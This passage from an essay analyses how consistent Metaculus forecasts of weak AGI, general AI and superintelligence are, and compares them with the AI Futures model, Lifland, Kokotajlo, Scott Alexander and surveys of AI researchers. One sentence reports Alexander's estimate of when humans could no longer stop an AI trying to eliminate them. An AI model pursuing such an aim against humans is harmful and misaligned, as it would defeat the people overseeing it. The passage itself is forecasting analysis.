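where f(w) is the probability density of weak AGI arriving at time w. In words, one takes each possible AGI date, finds the chance that the interval is short enough to end by t, and averages these chances according to how likely each AGI date is.

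This requires a curve for each forecast. For the weak AGI date, a lognormal curve with an adjustable starting point matches the median and both quartiles. For the interval, a lognormal curve with a separate spread on each side does the same. The October 2025 calculation uses the weak AGI median and quartiles from 28 October and the interval figures from 30 October. All the superintelligence dates in the next table are calculated this way. They are approximate, and a different curve could move them by several months.

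| | October 2025: median (quartiles) | Second half of 2026: median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, if later AGI always means a longer interval | Jun 2030 (Jan 2027 to Aug 2042) | Jan 2030 (Jun 2027 to Aug 2039) |
| Superintelligence, if the interval is independent of the AGI date | mid-2033 (Oct 2028 to about 2046) | Jan 2032 (Aug 2028 to spring 2041) |
| Superintelligence, if later AGI always means a shorter interval | early 2034 (early 2031 to early 2044) | spring 2032 (spring 2030 to late 2039) |
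| General AI, Metaculus forecast | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

Adding the medians is correct under the top row's assumption of perfect positive dependence, which means that futures with later AGI always have longer intervals. The future with the median AGI date then also has the median interval, and the same holds at the quartiles, so those can be added too. In October 2025, these sums would have put superintelligence before general AI at the median and both quartiles. In the newest figures, they still do at the lower quartile and the median, but not at the upper quartile.

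Assuming independence moves the October 2025 median for superintelligence about three years later, from June 2030 to mid-2033, the same as the median for general AI. The lower quartiles also match, and the upper quartiles are less than a year apart. This is still strange, because if superintelligence never comes first and the two dates have the same distribution, they must coincide in every future. The first system to assemble the model Ferrari would then also have to equal the best humans at everything. The newest figures look much more reasonable. Under independence, the median for superintelligence is about 14 months after the median for general AI, and the upper quartile is more than four years later.

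A moderate correlation between the AGI date and the interval gives results in between. If the correlation is 0.5 after both are converted to a bell-curve scale, the October 2025 figures put the median for superintelligence in early 2032, about a year and a half before the median for general AI. The newest figures put it in early 2031, a few months after the median for general AI, and the two medians conflict only if the correlation is above roughly 0.6.

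Metaculus publishes each forecast separately, so outsiders can't tell how its users think the date of weak AGI and the interval to superintelligence are correlated. Without an assumption about that correlation, the October 2025 forecasts only place the median date for superintelligence between July 2028 and early 2041. The later limit follows from the fitted curves, which gave an 83% chance of weak AGI by early 2034 and a 67% chance of an interval under 6.9 years. The chance that at least one of these conditions fails is at most 17% plus 33%, so there is at least a 50% chance that both hold and superintelligence arrives by early 2041. The earlier limit assumes that no system had qualified as weak AGI by the end of October 2025. Superintelligence before July 2028 would then require an interval shorter than the median forecast of 32.8 months.

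### Which way the dependence probably goes

Fast AI progress should bring weak AGI forward and shorten the wait from then to superintelligence, while a shortage of computing power or a failure of current methods would do the opposite. This is a reason to expect positive dependence between the date of weak AGI and the length of the wait.

Disagreement between forecasters adds to the positive dependence between the AGI date and the interval in a pooled forecast. One forecaster might expect weak AGI in 2027 and superintelligence a year later, while another expects weak AGI in 2040 and superintelligence ten years later. Even if both think the interval doesn't depend on the AGI date, anyone who pools their forecasts and then learns that weak AGI arrived in 2027 should put more trust in the first forecaster, and so expect a short interval.

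The weak AGI criteria are a reason to expect the opposite, because a delay in testing a capable system on *Montezuma's Revenge* makes the interval start later without making it end later. The more forecasters worry about such delays, the more a late AGI date should go with a short interval.

A later AGI date seems more likely to go with a longer interval than a shorter one, because the pace of AI progress could change the interval by decades, while the formalities can shift its start by only a few years. If so, the October 2025 forecasts were incoherent, although combining the distributions properly reduces the conflict. The newest forecasts are coherent unless the dependence is strong.

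### An oracle that arrives too late

The two direct interval questions allow a cleaner test, because both intervals start at weak AGI and the test needs no assumption about dependence. An AI that can do everything as well as the best humans should also be able to answer questions that well, so an oracle should arrive no later than a superintelligent AI. If it does, each quartile of the oracle forecast must be no higher than the same quartile of the superintelligence forecast.

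| Reading | Oracle: median (quartiles), months | Superintelligent AI: median (quartiles), months |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 19.7 (4.5 to 119) | 42.2 (12.1 to 142) |
| Late October 2025 | 22.4 (5.0 to 159) | 32.8 (9.5 to 135) |
| By April 2026 | 28.8 (5.9 to 173) | 34.5 (9.4 to 124) |

The forecasts passed this test in late 2024. The oracle's upper quartile was 24 months too high by October 2025 and 49 months too high by April 2026. The lower quartile and the median were still in the right order, so forecasters expect an oracle first if progress is fast and a superintelligent AI first if progress is slow.

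The four-year violation amounts to only about five percentage points of probability, because the forecasts are on a logarithmic scale, where the upper tail is thin and stretched out. Curves fitted to the April 2026 forecasts give a superintelligent AI about an 80% chance of arriving within 173 months and an oracle 75%. The two curves cross at about four and a half years, and before that the oracle is more likely to have arrived.

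Differences in the definitions might explain part of this. A superintelligent AI only has to equal the best humans, whereas an oracle answers at a superhuman level, so an AI that tied with the best experts could count as superintelligent before it counted as an oracle. But that would make the oracle harder to reach in both fast and slow futures, and the forecasts show the reverse order in the fast ones. Together, the two definitions could still produce the observed pattern if AI quickly far surpassed human experts in fast futures and stayed near their level for years in slow ones.

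The tails of the forecasts give little support to another possible explanation, that companies may never build a system that only answers questions because one that also acts is more useful. Forecasters who expected this, and thought an acting system would not count as an oracle, would put more probability on a very long wait. In late 2024 the oracle forecast put 16.1% on a wait of more than 30 years. casens's question had 10.7% above 50 years, and interpolating between that figure and the upper quartile gives about 15% above 30 years. If many forecasters had expected nobody to build an oracle, the oracle forecast's share above 30 years should have been clearly higher than that.

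### Whether the forecasts move together

Changes in the forecasts over time offer another, weaker test. If an early AGI date goes with a short interval, news that moves the AGI date earlier should also shorten the interval forecast. News about formalities, such as a delay in testing an existing system, should move the two forecasts in opposite directions.

Between late 2024 and August 2025, the median forecast date for weak AGI moved six months earlier, and the forecast interval to superintelligence fell from 42.2 to 32.3 months. Assuming perfect positive dependence, the late 2024 quartiles imply a fall to about 33 months. The match is almost too close, since that assumption leaves no room for uncertainty about how the AGI date affects the interval.

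The next move did not follow the same pattern. By the end of October 2025, the weak AGI date had moved six months later. Perfect positive dependence would have raised the interval to about 44 months, and a pure delay in testing would have cut it to about 26, but it rose only to 32.8. A mixture of both kinds of news could explain such a small change, but so could forecasters revising their AGI date without looking at the interval question.

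The general AI forecasts moved further, with little effect on the intervals at first. Between late 2024 and early 2025, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved nearly 28 months earlier, to 4 April 2030. Over about the same period, the median wait for an oracle went from 19.7 months to 19.1. News strong enough to bring general AI forward by more than two years should probably have changed that wait by more than 3%. By August, the general AI median had moved back to July 2032.

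From late 2024 to October 2025, the gap between the two AGI medians also grew, from 57 months to 68, while the interval to superintelligence shortened from 42.2 months to 32.8. If general AI must come before superintelligence, we would expect the interval to lengthen as general AI moves further from weak AGI. The more recent changes are more consistent with each other. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from 15 March 2026, gives a median of September 2032 for general AI. The newest median is 22 months earlier, and the interval has fallen from 34.5 months in spring to 28.1.

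With so few readings, any of these changes could be a coincidence. They also don't directly show how one forecast depends on the other, since news can affect the interval without changing the AGI date. The clearest finding is that one forecast often moves a lot while the other stays the same.

### Why the forecasts may not fit

Forecasters may be answering the interval question's title instead of its criteria. The title has "weak" in brackets, and a forecaster in a hurry could read it as the time from AGI, in the ordinary sense of human-level AI, to superintelligence. If most forecasters had something like general AI in mind, the newest figures would put superintelligence at about March 2033, 28.1 months after November 2030, and the conflict would disappear from every reading in the first table.

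There is some evidence of such misreading. *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent* treats the interval question as a forecast of the gap between the two AGI milestones, although the question ends with superintelligence. If someone who set out to compare the questions confused the endpoints, less careful forecasters probably do too. The mistake made the inconsistency look smaller than it was, because the post compared 57 months with 25.8 months as two estimates of the same gap. The wait for superintelligence (25.8 months) should be longer than the wait for general AI (57 months).

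The key factors that users attach to the general AI question are another sign of inattention. The March 2026 page in Longterm Wiki lists a loss of funding for AI companies as a reason for an earlier date, with 16 votes, and reliable AI agents as a reason for a later one, with 10. Either users misunderstood the form, or the site displayed the directions backwards and few people minded. These votes are not forecasts, so they show only that some users pay little attention to detail.

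The interval forecasts and the AGI dates could also conflict because different people made them. A reply to *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent* suggests that some forecasters may not know about the other questions, and that those who answer each one may have different ideas about AI. People who seek out a question on superintelligence may be more likely to expect a fast takeoff than the larger group that forecasts AGI.

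Recency weighting reduces the effective size of each group. The number of equally weighted votes that would carry the same information is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With weights proportional to e^√n, 240 forecasters are equivalent to about 56 equal votes, 357 to about 70 and 1,800 to about 160. With so few effective votes, a handful of recent forecasts could easily produce the five-point violation in the oracle test. They could less easily produce a three-year gap that appeared in some form in all four readings.

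Old forecasts are another cause, and they affect dates more than intervals. If someone forecast in 2024 that weak AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by mid-2026 and never updated the forecast, that 40% is now assigned to dates that have passed. A forecast of 30 months from AGI to superintelligence doesn't expire in the same way. Someone in the same reply thread mentions that keeping all of one's forecasts up to date is difficult.

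Out-of-date forecasts may explain much of the remaining conflict. Metaculus's newest forecast for weak AGI puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which has already passed. Some of that may be deliberate, because a panel could still decide that an existing system qualified. But if all of it is out of date, removing it moves the weak AGI median to about June 2028. Adding 28.1 months gives October 2030, about two weeks before the general AI median. The same correction would also move the general AI median later, but only by a few months, because less of its probability is in the past. The 10-month gap would still shrink by more than half.

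Such errors last because forecasters have little incentive to correct them. One reply to *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent* suggests that nobody has taken the chance to profit from them, but Metaculus, unlike Manifold, has no shares to buy. Someone who notices an inconsistency on Metaculus can only submit a forecast, which counts as one among many, or write a comment.

Metaculus's scoring also gives forecasters little reason to return to an old question. The reward for accuracy over so many decades is tiny, and one of the scores evaluates only the forecasts standing at a set "spot scoring time", so later revisions can't improve it. That time was 31 December 2021 for the casens question, a day after it opened, and 20 January 2020 for Anthony's weak AGI question, two days after it opened.

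Misreading of the title is the most plausible main cause of the gap between superintelligence and general AI, because it would affect every reading and requires no unusual beliefs about AI. It can't explain the oracle test, where both titles start from weak AGI, but the small number of forecasters is enough to explain that result. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one commenter goes further, arguing that forecasts of something unprecedented over such long periods are pure noise. The reply is that some people who followed the field closely in 2018 and 2019 did foresee the importance of text prediction, so careful reasoning can help. Both could be right about different people, since a weighted median of everyone won't necessarily follow a few good forecasters.

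### Questions that would settle it

A yes/no question on whether superintelligence will come before general AI, under the existing Metaculus definitions, would test the premise that general AI comes first. If forecasters gave it a 2% chance, they would be accepting that premise, and the conflict between their dates would be a plain error. If they gave it 30%, they would see some way for a superintelligence to exist without meeting the general AI criteria, perhaps because of secrecy or the rule against specialist subsystems.

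Metaculus could also ask forecasters for the date of superintelligence, using the interval question's definition. Comparing that date with the general AI date would require no assumption about dependence, because each quartile for superintelligence must be later than the same quartile for general AI. A question on the interval from general AI to superintelligence would test whether forecasters are misreading the starting point. If they gave about 28 months from both general AI and weak AGI, most of them would probably not be distinguishing between the two.

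Joint forecasts would supply the missing information about how the dates depend on each other. One group of forecasters could enter complete scenarios, each with a probability and separate dates for weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence. The site could warn anyone who put superintelligence first. Twenty scenarios from each person would be enough to calculate the median interval, the quartiles and the correlation directly. But entering them takes much more effort than moving a curve, so fewer people would take part.

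Conditional questions require less work. Forecasters would give a separate interval for weak AGI in 2027, in 2028 or 2029, in the early 2030s and later. Weighting each answer by the probability of AGI in that period would give a distribution for the superintelligence date that already accounts for how the interval depends on the AGI date. On the page of casens's question, Metaculus links to a similar question about how the existential risk from AGI depends on its arrival time. In October 2025, 104 forecasters put that risk at 53% for AGI by the end of 2024, 40% for 2025 to 2029 and 29% for the 2030s. They believed that the arrival date affects what follows, and they were willing to answer period by period. The drawback is that AGI can arrive in only one period, so the answers for the other periods can't be scored.

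Better incentives would help any of these designs. Some long-range forecasting tournaments use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Forecasters can then get a score within months instead of waiting for the event. The method works only if the best way to predict the other group is to think hard about the question, and it could reward an error that both groups share, such as reading only the question's title.

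Metaculus could investigate the conflict without asking a new question, since it already holds its users' individual forecasts. It could publish medians for only the people who answered all three questions, giving each person the same weight throughout. If the conflict disappeared, differences between the groups of forecasters would be the likely cause. If it remained, the same people would be giving inconsistent answers, and Metaculus could show each of them the dates that their own forecasts imply.

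## How surveys, models and named forecasters see the same interval

Metaculus's newest median for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, 28.1 months, is shorter than some published estimates and longer than others. Those estimates come from a computer simulation, individual forecasters and surveys of AI researchers. Their intervals start and end at different points, so two people who agree completely about the future of AI could still give very different numbers.

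### A model in three stages

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over coding. In December 2025 it replaced the calculations behind that scenario with a simulation of research at a leading AI company. The announcement, *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power, AI's own help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing the assumption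 about doublings could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. This is mainly a problem for the interval's start date, and less so for its length.

In the second stage, AI acquires what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in this skill and can do all of the company's AI research. How long that takes depends on how good the AI's research taste is when it takes over coding, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the benefit of faster coding.

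The third stage is self-improvement without human researchers. Better judgement speeds up research, but good ideas also become harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of the company's software, and suppose that judgement grows in proportion to S^m while increasing difficulty divides the growth rate of S by S^β. With computing power and coding held fixed, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β). Judgement doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m), so each doubling takes b times as long as the one before:

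b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is greater than β, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the inputs are very uncertain, and the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations. In 17% of the simulations, they speed up at least as sharply as in the older model, where b was about 0.7.

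If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when b is 0.7 and 45 months when it is 1.2. Real progress could be faster in both cases because the company would also be adding computing power.

Two milestones near the end of the model matter for comparison with other forecasts. Expert-level AI, which the group calls TED-AI, can match or beat leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Superintelligence must outperform the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. The Metaculus question by casens requires only equality with the best humans, but it includes physical tasks, which the model leaves out.

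### What the modellers believe

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. The median simulation took about five years. Lifland's own forecast was faster, with a 30% chance within one year and 60% within three.

He made the larger change because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thinks progress in them could still bring superintelligence within three years if software improvements alone were not enough. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer expensive experiments.

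Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also moved some of the model's probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and his median was about a year and a half. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on when the automated coder will arrive, and he doubted that 2026 would bring much evidence about takeoff. He thinks people disagree mainly about how to model takeoff at all, not about the values of particular inputs.

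In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, Lifland put his median time from automated coder to superintelligence at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. The interview was probably recorded months earlier, since he mentions Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as new since his last official forecast.

Lifland's answers also show why subtracting medians can mislead. His median dates were about 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for expert-level AI and 2036 for superintelligence. Subtracting these dates gives three years from the automated coder to expert-level AI and four years from the automated coder to superintelligence, but his direct estimates of those intervals were only 1.25 and two years.

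The group's second-quarter update for 2026 made the model's takeoff somewhat slower. A company can't benefit fully from a better training method until it has used the method to train a new model, and the earlier version had left out that delay. After seeing early results from a test of AI's research judgement, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly that judgement improves, which makes takeoff faster. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, added a 25% chance that unmodelled delays would stretch the time from automated coder to expert-level AI to at least six months.

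The update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out government intervention and deliberate slowdowns. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for both. All else being equal, leaving them out should make the group's interval shorter than a forecast of what will actually happen.

In the model, an early AGI date tends to go with a short interval. Of the simulations that reach a milestone close to the automated coder in 2027, 35% have stronger feedback than the older model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Some inputs speed up research both before and after that milestone, which shortens both waits. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if AGI comes late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, and the first AGI systems might use it inefficiently at first, leaving a lot of room for rapid improvement.

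### One forecaster, two endpoints

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts the time from AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to each of two later milestones. The first is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may lead in each field. His median for that interval is 4 years, with quartiles of 1 and 10 years.

His main argument is that AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many domains. He thinks the distance from expert to genius is smaller, so AI should cross it in less time. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. But those games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself indefinitely, which is much harder in a field like biology.

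The other milestone is AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. His median for this milestone is 10 years, with quartiles of 2 and 50. The forecaster, starting point and forecast date are the same for both milestones, so changing the endpoint alone multiplies the median by 2.5 and the upper quartile by five.

Alexander separately gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of it. On his median estimates, AI would outperform geniuses before ordinary offices had finished adopting AI that matches their staff. He also estimates a median of ten years from AGI to the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI trying to eliminate them. If he is right, the time left to respond could be longer than the time to superhuman AI, but he describes this second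 figure as a rough attempt to combine his other estimates.

### What AI researchers answer

Surveys of researchers give much longer intervals. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports on a questionnaire that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated how long it would take to go from machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within 30. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of about 12 years.

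AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences a similar question. The interval starts with high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It ends with machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. In 2016 the median probability of reaching that endpoint was 10% within two years and 50% within 30. In 2022 the 30-year figure was 60%.

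The 2016 respondents thought a dramatic acceleration of technology was more likely than vastly better machines. They gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up sharply, for example tenfold, within two years, and a median 80% chance that it would within 30. Alexander estimates a longer wait for rapid technological progress than for superhuman AI. But his threshold is a hundredfold acceleration, so the two views do not necessarily conflict.

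*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all of the survey's questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022. The newest edition dates from December 2024 but came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 responses, of which the researchers analysed 1,580. The forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than the date in the 2023 survey.

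The same survey's respondents gave a date 56 years later, 2098, for when AI could automate every occupation. This makes little sense if they took both definitions literally, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. If a change of wording can move a date that far, the exact number of years that researchers put between two unfamiliar milestones deserves little weight.

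*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises selection effects as another problem, because such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' newest sample could instead be biased toward later AGI dates, because it probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who tend to expect AGI sooner. Those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the survey's addresses.

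A much smaller survey of 103 researchers, conducted by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, suggests why many researchers might expect a long wait. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% believed that AGI already exists, but only 5.9% believed that superintelligence does. At least 16% therefore thought that the interval had begun but not ended.

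About 52% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The share who said the same of superintelligence was 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. So at least 17% thought current methods might be enough for AGI but that superintelligence would need a breakthrough, which could take years or decades, or might never come.

### The case for a long interval

Alexander sets out an argument for a long interval, although he doesn't fully accept it. New technology usually depends on many people tinkering with earlier technology. For example, people discover the faults and uses of a better machine tool only after factories have worked with it for a while. If each generation of technology takes more than a year to spread before the next becomes possible, a hundred years of progress can't happen in one year, no matter how much intelligence is available.

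He replies that the pace has already risen by many orders of magnitude, since people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC. This shows that the limit has changed over history, but not that it can rise a hundredfold within a few years. Much of the earlier acceleration came from a larger population and better communication, which took centuries to develop.

The tinkering argument is much stronger for technology than for intelligence. An AI could surpass every physicist without any factory adopting its inventions. Something else would have to cause a long wait for that kind of superintelligence, and in the AI Futures model the most plausible cause is limited computing power for experiments. If the difficulty of finding new ideas also grows faster than the AI's judgement improves, progress slows until more chips arrive.

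Lifland expects growth in computing power to slow down a lot in the 2030s. A company that automated its research in 2033 without strong feedback could therefore wait many years for superintelligence. The main counterargument, which underlies his faster personal forecast, is that AI would also help design and produce chips. This makes a wait of several decades hard to defend unless chip production is also hard to automate, or current methods cannot reach superintelligence at all.

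### The forecasts together

The medians for the Müller and Bostrom survey and the AI Futures model are approximate, and the survey median was calculated from the fitted curve.

| Forecast | From | To | Median | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Weak AGI | Equal to the best humans at every task, including physical ones | 2.3 years | Quartiles 0.7 and 9.8 years |
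| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated coder | Far beyond the best humans at cognitive tasks | 5 years | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 |
| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Same as the model | 2 years | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3, 80% within about 10 |
| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Equal to top experts at cognitive tasks | 1.25 years | – |
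| Kokotajlo's own view | Automated coder | Same as the model | 1.5 years | – |
| Alexander, June 2026 | 90% of knowledge work | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years | Quartiles 1 and 10 years |
| Alexander, June 2026 | 90% of knowledge work | A century of technology in a year | 10 years | Quartiles 2 and 50 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Typical human level in most professions | Far beyond every human in most professions | 12 years | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
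| AI Impacts, 2016 | Better and cheaper than humans at every task | Vastly better at all professions | 30 years | 10% within 2 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same as 2016 | Same as 2016 | Under 30 years | 60% within 30 years |

The gap between Alexander's two rows comes almost entirely from their different endpoints. The starting point also matters. Lifland's median for reaching expert-level AI is more than half of his median for the whole interval, so counting from there would probably cut his two years to less than one.

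The model and Lifland's view share the same milestones, so the median drops from five years to two because of his beliefs about chips, the wider economy and less expensive research. Such beliefs can change the median about as much as Alexander's change of endpoint does.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave a median of 30 years, and definitions can't explain why it is so long. AI Impacts starts the interval later than anyone else in the table, when machines already beat people at everything, and a vast fall in cost is enough to end it. Both choices should shorten the interval. Most of the researchers must have given little weight to rapid feedback, or answered without thinking through what such machines could do for AI research. Their answers also predate current AI systems.

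Metaculus forecasters differ from Alexander in a similar way. Their interval starts at weak AGI, a lower bar than Alexander's 90% of knowledge work, and ends when AI equals the best humans at every physical and mental task, which seems harder than his endpoint of outdoing geniuses in most fields. The Metaculus interval should therefore be longer than his four years, but its median is 2.3 years. The forecasters may expect stronger feedback than he does, or think the untested video game will delay the official arrival of weak AGI. They may also have misread the question as starting from human-level AI, in which case they disagree with him less than it appears.

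Lifland's estimate of two years seems close to the Metaculus figure, but this is partly accidental, because he starts from AI that can replace a company's programmers, requires a larger lead over humans, ignores robots and assumes that nobody slows development down. The similar spread of the two forecasts is more informative. Lifland gives a 30% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than about ten, and the curve fitted to the Metaculus forecast gives 32% and 25%. Both allow for strong feedback that brings superintelligence within months and for shortages of computing power that delay it by a decade.
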